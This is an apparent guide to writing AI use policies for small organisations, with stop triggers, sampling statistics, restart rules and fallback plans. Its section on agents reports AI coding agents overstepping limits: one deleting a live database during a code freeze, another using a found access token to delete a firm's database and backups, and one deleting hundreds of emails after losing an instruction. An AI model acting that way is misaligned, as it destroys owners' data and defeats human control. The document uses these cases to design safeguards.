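| Written threshold in sight, shortly after an incident | OpenAI paused part of its training (August 2026) | Partly; it acted early, but more narrowly than the framework's halt | Two weeks of some training; largest run on hold until 28 August |
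| Incident | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September 2026) | No | Lost training time |
| Judgement after internal tests | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No | A release planned for October |
| Judgement | Anthropic postponed pre-training (November 2026) | No | At least six weeks on its next model |
| Judgement | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models (November 2026) | No | Delayed sales |
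| Judgement, turned into a rule for future models | Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait (November 2026) | No | Probably a few days of research per model |

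## What a small organisation can borrow from developers' policies

The accountancy practice would not slow AI development by giving up its chatbot, but it still faces a small version of the developers' problem. Its manager has to decide how much checking she will give up to keep pace. A rival practice may answer clients within the hour, a client may ask why his letter took three days, and staff may already be using tools that nobody approved.

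### How strong the pressure is

In the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin report on more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Half the firms thought they risked falling behind competitors unless they used AI more, including about three quarters of those already using AI and 44% of the rest. This worry may lead firms to adopt AI, or using AI may make them more aware of what rivals could do with it. The firms were all customers of online platforms, so they are probably keener on technology than most.

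Official statistics suggest that fewer competitors use AI than many owners fear. According to the OECD (2026), 17.4% of small firms used AI in 2025, compared with 52.0% of large ones. In professional and scientific services, which include accountants, the share was 36.8% across firms of all sizes.

The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* draws on interviews with a representative sample of over 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024. In 31% of firms, the person interviewed or a colleague used generative AI, though the survey may have missed staff who use it without telling anyone. Only 2% of firms prohibited it, and no more than a third of those using it were setting internal guidelines. Most firms where people used generative AI had therefore neither banned it nor set guidelines for it.

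British charities have adopted AI more widely, and many also have no rules for it. In a survey of 807 charities summarised in Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities' AI adoption continues* (2026), 79% routinely used AI and 44% were doing nothing to manage its risks. The article reports that 36% of small charities have an AI policy. Charity Times' *'Squeezed organisational finances' biggest barrier to charities' digital progress* describes that 36% as having a policy or developing one, so the share with a finished policy may be lower. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports in *Bridging the gap* that without a policy, staff often use AI tools informally, which leads to friction.

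The share of charities reporting a lack of trust in AI tools rose from 15% to 35% in a year, while use also rose slightly. This is consistent with some charities adopting AI because they felt they had to. In Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1* (2026), about six in ten respondents strongly agreed that their charity could not risk ignoring AI.

An organisation can also start using AI without deciding to, when a supplier adds it to software the organisation already has. In its *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says its staff should consider whether AI forms a minor part of any software they buy.

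The benefits of keeping up with AI are often modest. When Bianchini and colleagues asked firms what value they got from AI, 44% reported little or no effect and 21% reported a significant or transformational one. These are the firms' own impressions, but they suggest that many small organisations could stop using AI for a few days and lose very little.

### What transfers and what does not

Developers' policies are long because they cover dangers that could kill thousands of people. A small organisation can use the same structure but omit most of the contents.

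| Developer's rule | Small organisation's version | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on a model's dangerous capabilities | Trigger based on an error, a data leak, a change by the supplier or unsanctioned AI use | The form transfers; the threshold does not |
| Capability tests | Rereading a sample of finished work | Well, as a check on the work |
| Named people who decide | The manager, with a deputy for holidays | Well |
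| Restart condition | Somebody has found the cause and changed the check | Well |
| Change log | A dated list of changes and reasons at the end of the policy | Well |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | Two weeks of trying a new tool on old work before using it for clients | Well, for changes that staff can see |
| Regular Risk Report | A list of incidents for the partners, trustees or school governors | Partly, since few outsiders will read it |
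| Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators | A colleague or trustee who did not do the work | Poorly |
| Competitor clause | None | Leave it out |

Capability thresholds don't transfer, partly because a small organisation cannot run the tests, and partly because the same model can be safe for one task and unsafe for another. If a chatbot gets one figure in 200 wrong and is used to write letters containing 40 figures each, about 18% of the letters will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). The same chatbot would be adequate for suggesting titles for the office newsletter. A small organisation should therefore approve particular uses, whereas a developer has to judge the model as a whole.

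The practice does have one advantage over a developer: it can safely observe its trigger. The accountants can compare a letter with the client's file and see whether the tax figure is right. This check takes little effort and measures something close to the harm they want to prevent, provided that somebody rereads the letters.

Naming the person who decides when to stop is worth borrowing because, in a small office, everybody may assume that somebody else will do it. The practice can also improve on Anthropic's arrangement, under which employees can report a problem but cannot hold up a decision. It could let any of its six people stop the chatbot but only the manager restart it. The practice can allow this more easily than a developer can, because a mistaken stop would only slow its letters for a day, whereas a developer might lose weeks of training.

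Restart conditions are often easier to write for an office than for a developer. If a wrong figure in a letter turns out to come from last year's tax table, the practice can see whether it has fixed the problem. Sometimes nobody will find out why the chatbot made a mistake, because the practice cannot look inside it. The manager should then ask whether the new check would have caught the error.

Each entry in the change log takes a line of text, and the log records when an organisation dropped a promise, as Anthropic's did. In the accountancy practice, an entry might read "30 January: second check suspended because of tax returns". A manager who has to write and sign that entry may decide to keep the check.

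A customer benefits more from a two-week wait than Anthropic does, because thousands of other customers are using the new product in the meantime and some of them will find its faults. But a supplier can replace the model behind a chat window without announcing it, and then nobody in the office knows to start waiting. Regular rereading protects better against unannounced changes.

Outside review is hard for a small organisation to borrow because no six-person practice could pay for anything like METR's investigation of Anthropic. The practice also needs it less, since clients eventually see the letters, whereas the public never sees most of what happens inside an AI company. A charity can ask a trustee to look at its incidents, although ICAEW reports that 46% of charities have no trustee with digital skills. A trustee without those skills may be unable to assess the tool, but can still ask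 whether anyone checked for problems if the list of incidents is empty.

#### Why the competitor clause should go

Anthropic's argument that a developer that pauses alone may not make the world safer doesn't apply to an accountancy practice. A practice that stops sending out unchecked letters makes its own clients safer whatever other practices do, because a careless rival harms the rival's clients.

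The clause would also apply all the time, because some practice is always cutting corners. And the practice can usually afford to stop without it. If a day without the chatbot costs £500, as in the earlier example, a five-day stop costs £2,500. That is an unwelcome loss in January, but it would not permanently put the practice behind its competitors. If the manager thinks the practice could not afford that, she should stop fewer uses, for instance by banning the chatbot from letters with figures in them and allowing it for everything else.

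A small organisation can decide in advance what it will not do to keep up with its competitors, even though it cannot slow the race among them or among AI developers. An accountancy practice might rule out sending a letter that no accountant has checked, even if a rival replies faster. A charity that runs a helpline might refuse to let a chatbot answer somebody in crisis, and a school might refuse to let software alone decide a pupil's final mark.

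The manager should work out the extra hours and lost business before she promises such a rule. If the practice sends 40 letters a week and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks will take ten hours a week. A rival that skips them can charge less, and some clients will leave for the lower fee. If she discovers this only when the first client complains about the bill, she will have to decide whether to keep the rule under the pressure it was supposed to remove.

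### What an AI use policy normally contains

The Australian Government's *AI policy guide and template* (2026) is a sample policy for organisations to adapt, while the ICO's policy applies to its own staff. The ICO aligned its policy with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among other guidance. Hong Kong's privacy regulator has published a checklist for employers writing rules on generative AI, and the University of Hong Kong summarises it for staff. Together, these documents cover the usual contents of an AI use policy.

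| Subject | Published example | What the accountancy practice might write |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | ICO: only approved AI tools, on approved devices | One named chatbot, through office accounts only |
| Permitted and forbidden uses | Australian Government: screen each proposed use and class it as, for example, normal, elevated or prohibited | Drafting and summarising are allowed; giving tax advice directly to clients is not |
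| Data | ICO: personal or confidential information only with permission, and no more than the task needs | No names, tax numbers or bank details |
| Human checking | ICO: a person reviews every output unless the responsible board agrees otherwise | Whoever signs a letter checks each figure against the file |
| Disclosure | ICO: label content that is wholly or substantially AI-generated | Tell new clients that staff draft letters with AI |
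| Responsibility | Australian Government: choose an accountable person before adopting a system | The practice manager |
| Incidents | Hong Kong checklist: report data breaches, unauthorised input of personal data, abnormal output and possibly unlawful output | Tell the manager the same day |
| Review date | Australian Government: once a year, or sooner after certain events | Every March, after the rush of tax returns |

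The rule on approved tools needs a list of the AI tools people actually use, including AI features inside other software. The ICO keeps such an inventory, and the Australian template calls it an AI register. In a small office, the quickest way to start one is to ask everyone which AI tools they used last week and promise that nobody will get into trouble for the answer.

The data rule also depends on ordinary computer security. Only 13% of the firms surveyed by Bianchini and colleagues regularly reviewed which staff had access to their information systems. These reviews matter more once an office installs an AI assistant that searches its files, because the assistant may show a trainee a payroll document that she already had permission to open but would not have found on her own.

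The ICO allows exceptions to human checking where the impact is low or other safeguards are in place. This is sensible, because people will soon stop respecting a rule that requires as much care for a lunch invitation as for a tax letter. The ICO also requires that advice of the kind accountants and lawyers give come from a licensed professional, who may use AI if somebody validates the work before sharing it. For the accountancy practice, this is the most important rule, because clients pay for an accountant's judgement.

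A disclosure rule can affect how carefully staff check AI drafts. ICO staff who have thoroughly reviewed or substantially edited an AI draft don't have to mention the AI. This exemption spares readers a label on every email, but it gives a hurried employee a reason to call a quick glance a thorough review. The practice can avoid this by telling clients it used the chatbot, whether or not anyone has checked the letter.

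Official documents also assume more people than a small organisation has. Besides ordinary staff, the Australian template lists a policy owner, policy approvers, a compliance monitor, a governance committee and an owner for each AI system. In a practice of six, the manager could fill nearly all of these roles, but somebody else should do the monitoring, at least for her own letters, because people tend to miss their own mistakes.

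AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI Policy* advises organisations to link their principles to expected behaviour, controls or decisions, and to consider shorter review cycles as technology and laws change. The first piece of advice is a good test for any line in a policy. "We use AI responsibly" fails this test because no employee would act differently after reading it.

### When the guidance calls for a stop

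The Australian template requires that people be able to pause, override or shut down AI systems "when necessary", and that the organisation be able to take them offline. This is not quite a pre-commitment, because the template does not specify any event that makes such action necessary. It lists three kinds of event that may trigger an early review of the policy: a significant AI-related incident, an important new technology, or a change in laws or standards. However, an organisation could follow the template fully and still keep using a faulty chatbot throughout the review.

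The Hong Kong checklist lists more specific events, and two of them, unauthorised input of personal data and abnormal output, would make good triggers for the accountancy practice. The response is to report the incident under the organisation's own response plan, so whether anybody stops using the tool depends on that plan. Under the ICO's policy, staff should raise concerns and incidents with their manager or the system's owner as soon as possible. The policy also covers re-evaluating and retiring AI tools.

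A general template can hardly be more precise than "when necessary", because the same text has to suit a hospital, a bank and a village school, and an error that should make one of them stop may be trivial for another. But that wording leaves the decision to be made under pressure, so each organisation has to add the specific events that should make it stop.

The template is more useful where it requires documented manual processes, so that work can continue when an AI system is offline. This makes a promise to stop easier to keep. If everyone in the practice still knows how to write a tax letter from the old templates, a day without the chatbot means slower letters. But if the practice has deleted the templates and hired fewer people because of the chatbot, the same day means missed deadlines, and the manager will look for reasons to say the trigger has not been met. Somebody should write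 a few letters without the chatbot each month to check that the practice still can.

### Legal duties that already have an if-then form

The law already requires organisations to follow some rules of this kind. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data must notify the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. This duty has applied since May 2018 and includes breaches that involve AI. For example, an accountant who pastes a client's tax file into an unapproved chatbot may well have caused a breach.

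The 72 hours run from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, and they include weekends. A manager who finds out at 4 p.m. on Friday has until 4 p.m. on Monday. The deadline will be much easier to meet if the policy already names who decides whether to notify and lists what the notice must contain. The duty to tell the regulator does not automatically require anyone to stop using the chatbot, so the practice has to add that requirement itself.

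The EU's AI Act can require deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to stop using a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 26*). High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and assessing students. A chatbot that drafts letters for an accountant to check would not normally count as high-risk.

If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people use it according to its instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority that supervises such products without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

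Suppose a school in the EU uses software to mark essays, and a teacher notices that pupils writing in their second language get lower marks for equally good work. The school must stop using the software if it reasonably suspects that it may discriminate, even without proof, as with Karnofsky's buffer. This applies even if the school followed the software's instructions.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as marking students' work and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

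The school could adopt the same rule now, and so could a school outside the EU. It would have to add a restart condition, because the duty to suspend doesn't include one. For example, it might resume using the software only after two teachers have marked a sample of essays without seeing the software's marks, and the gap between the two groups of pupils has disappeared. It would also need enough teachers to mark the remaining essays by hand, since such a suspicion is most likely to arise in the middle of the exam season.

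## How to write triggers and responses into an AI use policy

The example here is an invented advice charity with twelve staff, eight of whom advise people on rent arrears, debt and benefit claims. The charity uses AI to draft about 60 letters a week, summarise case notes and answer questions on its website. It already has the usual standing rules on approved tools, personal data and human checking, but nothing about what to do when something goes wrong. All the figures are made up, and another organisation would have to work out its own.

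### Rank the uses by the harm of an unnoticed error

The staff start by listing every use of AI and asking, for each one, what would happen if the AI made a mistake and nobody noticed. A newsletter full of clumsy sentences harms nobody, but one wrong date in a letter about an eviction could lead to a family losing its home.

| Use | A harmful mistake | Who might catch it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
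| Website answers about people's rights | A tenant reads that she can ignore a court letter | Nobody at the charity sees the answer before she does | 1 |
| Summaries of case notes | A false warning that a client is suicidal, or a missing appeal deadline | The adviser who held the interview, if she compares the summary with her notes | 2 |
| Letters | A wrong deadline, or a law that does not exist | The adviser who signs the letter | 3 |
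| Website answers about opening hours | A wasted journey | The visitor, the same day | 4 |

Letters come below summaries because somebody signs every letter, whereas a summary may go straight into the file. The next adviser will probably read the summary instead of the original notes.

The false warning in the table is based on real cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, looked at tools that record and write up social workers' conversations. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools for social care, and that some official records contained mistaken warnings of suicidal thoughts. Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), written for the institute, says the tools could also give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care.

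Social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write but differ widely on what it means to have a "human in the loop", according to a study quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. The charity therefore specifies that the adviser who held the interview must read the summary alongside her own notes on the same day, before she saves it. Clients are likely to care about this check too. The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School randomly assigned 1,127 carers to different scenarios and found that they were quite happy with an AI note-taker if a person checked its output, but strongly opposed to it if nobody did.

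### Choose the triggers

| Kind of trigger | The charity's version | How the charity finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A serious error reaches a client, a court or a case record | Staff, clients or other agencies tell the service manager |
| Measured error rate | Two serious errors in a batch of 50 checked letters | An adviser checks ten letters a week |
| Supplier's change | A new model, new data terms, a new power to act, or a security fault | The administrator reads the supplier's notices every Monday |
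| Change of use | Somebody wants to use a tool for a task that is not on the list | Staff ask before they start |
| Date | Permission for every use runs out on 30 June | The calendar |

Unlike the other triggers, the date applies even if nothing has gone wrong. On that date, the use ends unless someone renews permission for it. A gradual change of use is easy to overlook. For example, staff might start by having a tool summarise interviews and later let it suggest which clients need an urgent appointment.

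#### What counts as a serious error

The charity calls an error serious if it could make a client lose money, a home or a benefit, or miss a legal deadline. False statements in a record about a person's health, safety or conduct are also serious errors, as are citations of laws or court cases that do not exist.

Invented court cases have already damaged a housing claim. Haringey Law Centre in London was acting for a man whose council had not given him temporary housing while it reviewed his case. His barrister's written argument relied on a judgment that did not exist, according to the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The reference number given for that judgment belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also claimed that the law required the council to house the man during the review, when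 the law only allowed it to.

New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports on an earlier hearing involving five fictitious cases, which the solicitors called "minor citation errors". The judge could not establish whether AI had invented them, but still ordered the legal team to pay costs and referred them to their regulators.

The charity's trigger is a serious error in any work that involved AI, whoever introduced it. If the trigger were "an AI error", staff could spend a week arguing over whether the chatbot or an adviser had made up a case, while the chatbot went on drafting letters. The definition also stops the person who signed the letter from deciding afterwards that the error was minor.

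#### Changes made by the supplier

A supplier can cause a problem without announcing a change. Many offices use Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. A bug let it summarise confidential emails despite settings meant to prevent this, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026). The bug affected the Sent and Draft folders, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. It came to light on 21 January 2026, and a fix followed in February.

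If the charity had been using Copilot, checking letters would not have uncovered this fault, because every letter could have been correct. The charity therefore includes security faults among its supplier triggers and assigns one person to read the notices. The administrator also asks each tool the same ten questions every Monday. Chatbots' answers vary anyway, so one different answer proves little, but a sudden change in most of the answers may mean the supplier has replaced the model.

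New data terms matter most when clients type in details about themselves. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Public Sector Due Diligence On AI Systems Needs To Improve*, describes a chatbot used by public bodies that asked carers for a sick relative's name and medical conditions. It was unclear why the supplier needed this information, and its privacy notice gave no proper legal basis for using it. The charity therefore adds a test to its trigger to check whether the website assistant has begun to ask for anything not on the charity's own list.

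### How many errors should stop the tool

An incident trigger works only if somebody notices the harm and reports it. Staff may hesitate to report their own mistakes, particularly in professions like social work, where errors in AI-written notes could have "professional or legal repercussions" (Professional Social Work, *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*). So each week the administrator picks ten signed, AI-drafted letters at random. Before they go out, an adviser who did not work on those cases checks every figure, date and legal reference against the file or an official source.

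Serious errors may still be fairly common even if the first 30 letters contain none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a simple formula. If something has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. For 30 letters, that is 10%. If one letter in ten had a serious error, 30 letters in a row without one would still occur about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

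If 10% of letters had serious errors, the charity would be signing six seriously wrong letters a week. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 1%, it would need to check 300 letters without finding a serious error, which would take 30 weeks if it checked ten a week.

The charity decides to suspend AI drafting if it finds two or more serious errors in a batch of 50. If the true error rate is p, the chance of suspension is one minus the chances of finding no errors or exactly one:

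1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of finding no errors is 7.7% and the chance of finding exactly one is 20.2%. That leaves a 72% chance of finding two or more, which triggers suspension.

Factories use the same kind of rule to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts. The textbook chapter *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans* describes such a rule by the sample size and the maximum number of faulty items allowed in the sample. For the charity, these would be 50 and one. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains that the user sets an acceptable defect rate, an unacceptable defect rate, and the risk they will accept of a wrong decision in each direction. The charity regards 1% as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable.

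| Letters checked | Suspend at | Chance of suspension if the true rate is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 or more | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 20 | 2 or more | 2% | 26% | 61% |
| 50 | 1 or more | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| 50 | 2 or more | 9% | 72% | 97% |
| 50 | 3 or more | 1% | 46% | 89% |
| 100 | 3 or more | 8% | 88% | More than 99% |

With 50 letters, a lower cut-off catches more bad tools but also stops more good ones. Checking 100 letters and suspending at three errors is better on both counts, but it takes twice as much work. If each check takes ten minutes, checking ten letters a week takes an hour and 40 minutes, and checking 20 takes three hours and 20 minutes.

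The charity will complete about ten batches of 50 letters a year. Even if only 1% of letters are seriously wrong, it has about a 61% chance of suspending the tool at least once that year (1 − 0.911¹⁰). The staff should know this before they agree to the rule, or they may abandon it after the first false alarm. They should also count errors separately for each batch. A running count of the last 50 letters would cause more false alarms, because it would also catch two unrelated errors that were close together but in different batches.

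These figures assume that the checker finds every error. The medical paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a report finds no harm, how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If the charity's checker misses half the serious errors, the chance of suspension at a true rate of 5% falls from 72% to about 36%. The service manager can test the checker by planting wrong dates in a few practice letters and counting how many the checker finds.

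The batch rule is also slow. At a 5% error rate, the advisers would sign about 15 seriously wrong letters in the five weeks it takes to check 50, and the sample would probably catch only two or three of them. The charity therefore needs the incident trigger as well. A very small organisation, for example one that writes five AI-drafted letters a week, would do better to have a second person check every letter instead of a sample.

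### Fix the response and who decides

The charity attaches a particular response to each trigger. The mildest is extra checking, in which a second adviser reads everything the tool produces for ten working days. This makes sense after a change of model, when there may be nothing wrong. Under narrower use, advisers stop using the tool for the most dangerous tasks but keep it for the rest. For example, after one serious error reaches a client, they may still use AI for letters that contain no deadlines, sums of money or legal references. Suspension means nobody uses the tool for the affected task.

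A suspension has to remove access to the tool. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system, but the agent could still make them. An email asking advisers to stop using the chatbot has the same weakness, because they can still open it. The charity's administrator therefore removes the chatbot from their accounts.

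If a serious error has already reached anyone, the charity also tells the people affected, without waiting for them to complain. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the government that included a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to research that did not exist. Newsday reports that the government published it in July 2025 and posted a corrected version in October, after a university researcher had raised the alarm. The firm agreed to a partial refund (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). A client in debt is much less likely than a researcher to look up a court judgment, so the charity gives itself two working days to tell the client, explain the mistake and offer help, such as writing to the court to ask for more time.

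Any staff member may stop a use of AI immediately. The service manager then has until the end of the next working day to decide whether the event meets the trigger. Her deputy, the senior debt adviser, decides if she is away or if she signed the letter herself. If neither decides in time, the stop stays in force. Without this rule, a manager who disliked the answer could keep the tool running by delaying the decision.

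### Set the restart condition

The service manager must first find out why the errors happened or, if she can't, change the check so that it would have caught them. The charity then tests the tool on old cases with the personal details removed, without sending the letters it produces.

If the charity restarts after 30 correct test letters, a tool with a true error rate of 5% would pass the test 21% of the time. Requiring 60 correct letters cuts that to less than 5%, but a good tool with an error rate of 1% would then fail almost half the time. If the charity checks 95 letters and allows one serious error, the tool with the 5% error rate still passes less than 5% of the time, and the good one passes 75% of the time. The extra 35 letters take nearly six more hours to check.

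The charity chooses the test of 95 letters, which takes about 16 hours. It also decides that if the tool has not met the condition within three months, it will stop using the tool for letters and cancel the subscription. Without this time limit, a suspended tool could remain in the budget for years, and somebody would eventually switch it back on without the test.

### Prepare the fallback

Nobody will enforce a stop if the charity doesn't have the staff time to work without AI. Drafting and checking a letter with AI takes about 20 minutes, so 60 letters a week take 20 hours. Writing them from scratch at 45 minutes each would take 45 hours. Each of the eight advisers would have to find about three more hours a week, which they don't have.

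The fallback plan sorts the letters in advance. About 20 a week are urgent because they concern an eviction, a court date or an appeal. Advisers write these from scratch, which takes 15 hours in total. Another 25 are routine, and advisers can adapt standard letters in 20 minutes each, or 8 hours and 20 minutes in total. The remaining 15 can wait. The plan takes 23 hours and 20 minutes a week, only slightly more than the advisers spend on letters now.

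But the restart test takes another 16 hours, or eight hours a week over two weeks. By the end of the second week, 30 letters will also be waiting, and writing them by hand would take more than 22 hours. The plan therefore works for about two weeks. After that, the charity would have to bring in a temporary adviser or take on fewer new cases, and the trustees should decide beforehand which to do.

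The other uses are easier to replace. Advisers can write a five-line summary at the end of each interview. A page of answers checked by an adviser, with a telephone number for other questions, can replace the website assistant. The charity should try the plan once in a quiet week. It may discover, for example, that the only person who could switch off the website assistant has left.

### Write the clauses

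A vague clause can look complete until somebody tries to follow it. Here is one for the website assistant, next to a repaired version.

| Vague clause | Repaired clause |
|---|---|
| If the website assistant gives inaccurate information, staff should take appropriate action as soon as possible and restore the service when it is safe to do so. | If anyone reports a wrong answer about a person's rights, money or deadlines, whoever receives the report limits the assistant to opening hours and contact details within one hour. Within two working days, the service manager or her deputy searches the past 90 days of conversations for the same mistake, contacts anyone who left their details, and puts a correction on the page. The assistant may answer questions about rights again once the manager has dealt with the cause and an adviser has checked 60 test answers and found no serious error. |

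Under the vague clause, one staff member could switch the assistant off while another only reported the answer to the supplier, and both could claim to have followed the policy. The repaired clause also requires staff to look for other people who received the same answer. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that an organisation may have to investigate an error, find others it affected and put the harm right, even if the chatbot had no authority to promise anything.

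The same commentary describes the danger that a visitor may use the chatbot to send a message with legal consequences, and the message may never reach the right person. An error rate would not show this problem, because if someone types "I want to appeal", the assistant could explain the appeals process perfectly while the visitor assumes that the charity has started an appeal. The charity therefore has the assistant forward any message about an appeal, a complaint or a court date to an adviser and tell the visitor that nobody has acted on it yet.

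The clauses for the other everyday uses follow the same pattern.

> **Letters.** Ten signed, AI-drafted letters are chosen at random each week, and an adviser who did not work on the case checks each one before it goes out. If a second serious error is found in a batch of 50, the administrator removes the drafting tool from all accounts that day, and advisers follow the fallback plan. AI drafting may resume once 95 test letters contain no more than one serious error and the service manager has either recorded the cause or changed the check so that it would have caught the errors. If this takes longer than three months, we give up using AI to draft letters.

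> **Case notes.** Anyone who finds a serious error in an AI-written summary corrects the record and tells the service manager the same day. The administrator then switches the summaries off. Within two working days, the manager or her deputy tells the client and every agency that received the summary. Summaries may resume when advisers have compared every summary from the past 20 working days with the original notes, corrected any other errors, and changed the check that failed.

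> **Supplier's changes.** The administrator tells the service manager about any new model, new data terms, new power to act or security fault on the day she learns of it. After a change of model, a second adviser checks all the tool's work for ten working days. After new data terms or a security fault, the administrator cuts off the tool's access to client information until the manager or her deputy confirms in writing that the information is safe. New powers to act stay switched off until the charity approves them under the clause on agents.

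The clause on case notes is stricter than the one on letters. The charity acts after the first error because a false warning about a client can be passed from agency to agency. Having to check 20 days of summaries also gives staff a reason to compare them properly in the first place.

### Agents that can send, buy or delete

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails, ordering supplies or deleting old files. Checking a sample of its work is a poor safeguard because a single action may do irreversible damage. If one action in 1,000 is destructive and the agent takes 200 actions a week, there is an 18% chance of at least one destructive action each week (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), but a check of 50 actions would find no destructive actions 95% of the time.

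PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, suffered this kind of damage in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent found an access token (in effect, a password for software) elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the company's live database and backups, with no confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

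Accounts of the lasting damage differ. The Indian Express reported that significant gaps remained after a partial recovery, while PC Gamer described a happy ending thanks to Railway, which hosted the data. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, concluded that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing". Techzine adds that the token was meant for a limited function but in practice gave wide powers. Whoever sets up an agent therefore needs to check what its credentials allow.

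An agent may also lose an instruction it followed during a trial. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw suggest which of her emails to delete, and told it not to act without her permission. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to compress its record of the conversation, and Yue says it lost her instruction in the process. It deleted hundreds of emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

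The advisory firm IANS recommends strict limits on what agents can do by themselves, separate backups, and approval rules that depend on how much damage an action could cause (*I Violated Every Principle*, 2026). It also advises having an incident plan ready before using agents at all. Matching approval to the possible damage is sensible for a small office, because staff who have to approve 200 harmless actions a week will soon approve a dangerous one without reading it.

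> **Agents.** An AI agent works from its own account, which can read and draft but cannot send, buy or delete. After a month's trial on test data as large as our real files, the service manager may let it send named types of message or spend up to £50 a week from a prepaid card. Nobody may give it the power to delete. We keep backups where it cannot reach them. If it does anything we have not allowed or cannot explain, whoever notices disables its account at once, using the instructions on the office wall. The administrator changes every password it could have found. Within one working day, the manager or her deputy checks what it sent, bought or changed and tells anyone affected. The agent may resume only when she has fixed what allowed the action.

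A prepaid card limits the charity's losses to £50 a week, even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions. The ban on deleting means the staff spend a few minutes tidying up each month.

### When a funder or competitor wants it sooner

Suppose a funder offers the charity £40,000 a year if its website assistant can advise people on their benefit claims from April. The charity's tests will not finish until June, and another charity in the same town already offers the service. Nothing has gone wrong, so none of the other clauses applies.

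> **Pressure to adopt AI sooner.** If a funder, competitor or partner presses us to start a use of AI sooner, we still complete the tests. The director tells whoever is asking which tests remain and when we expect to finish them. She may give staff more time for testing, or start with a narrower use that has already passed. Only the trustees may shorten a test. They may vote to do so only if there is new evidence about the tool itself, and must wait at least 14 days after the request. The minutes record who asked, how much money was at stake and which test we shortened.

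The 14 days serve the same purpose as the two-day wait in the earlier chatbot launch example. Because the policy requires new evidence, a rival's launch is not enough by itself. But if the rival shares the results of 500 checked answers from the same tool, the trustees can consider them.

If the funder agrees to a June start and pays by the month, the clause costs the charity about £6,700. If the funder insists on April, the charity loses the whole £40,000, which might pay for one of its advisers.

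Waiting can also harm people who would have found out about a benefit two months earlier, and the narrower start is meant to help them. In April, the assistant could list the main benefits and give the advice line's number, without judging whether a particular person qualifies. The director can offer this to the funder in her first reply.

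## Whether staff follow written AI policies, and how to keep one in force

The charity's clauses will only work if its twelve staff know them and still follow them when they are busy. Surveys suggest that this does not happen in many organisations, and research on older kinds of written rule suggests some reasons why.

### What the surveys found

The most detailed figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with funding from KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. The team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

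Two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know. Their answers are only a rough guide to how many policies exist. A more recent American poll, reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), found that one in five employees were unsure whether their employer had adopted AI tools at all.

Staff can also know that a policy exists without knowing what is in it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) asked 65 people in one software organisation about AI policy. Forty-one said they knew of no policy, 18 said they knew of one but were unclear about the details, and only six said they knew the policy and followed it. The study did not establish whether the organisation had a policy.

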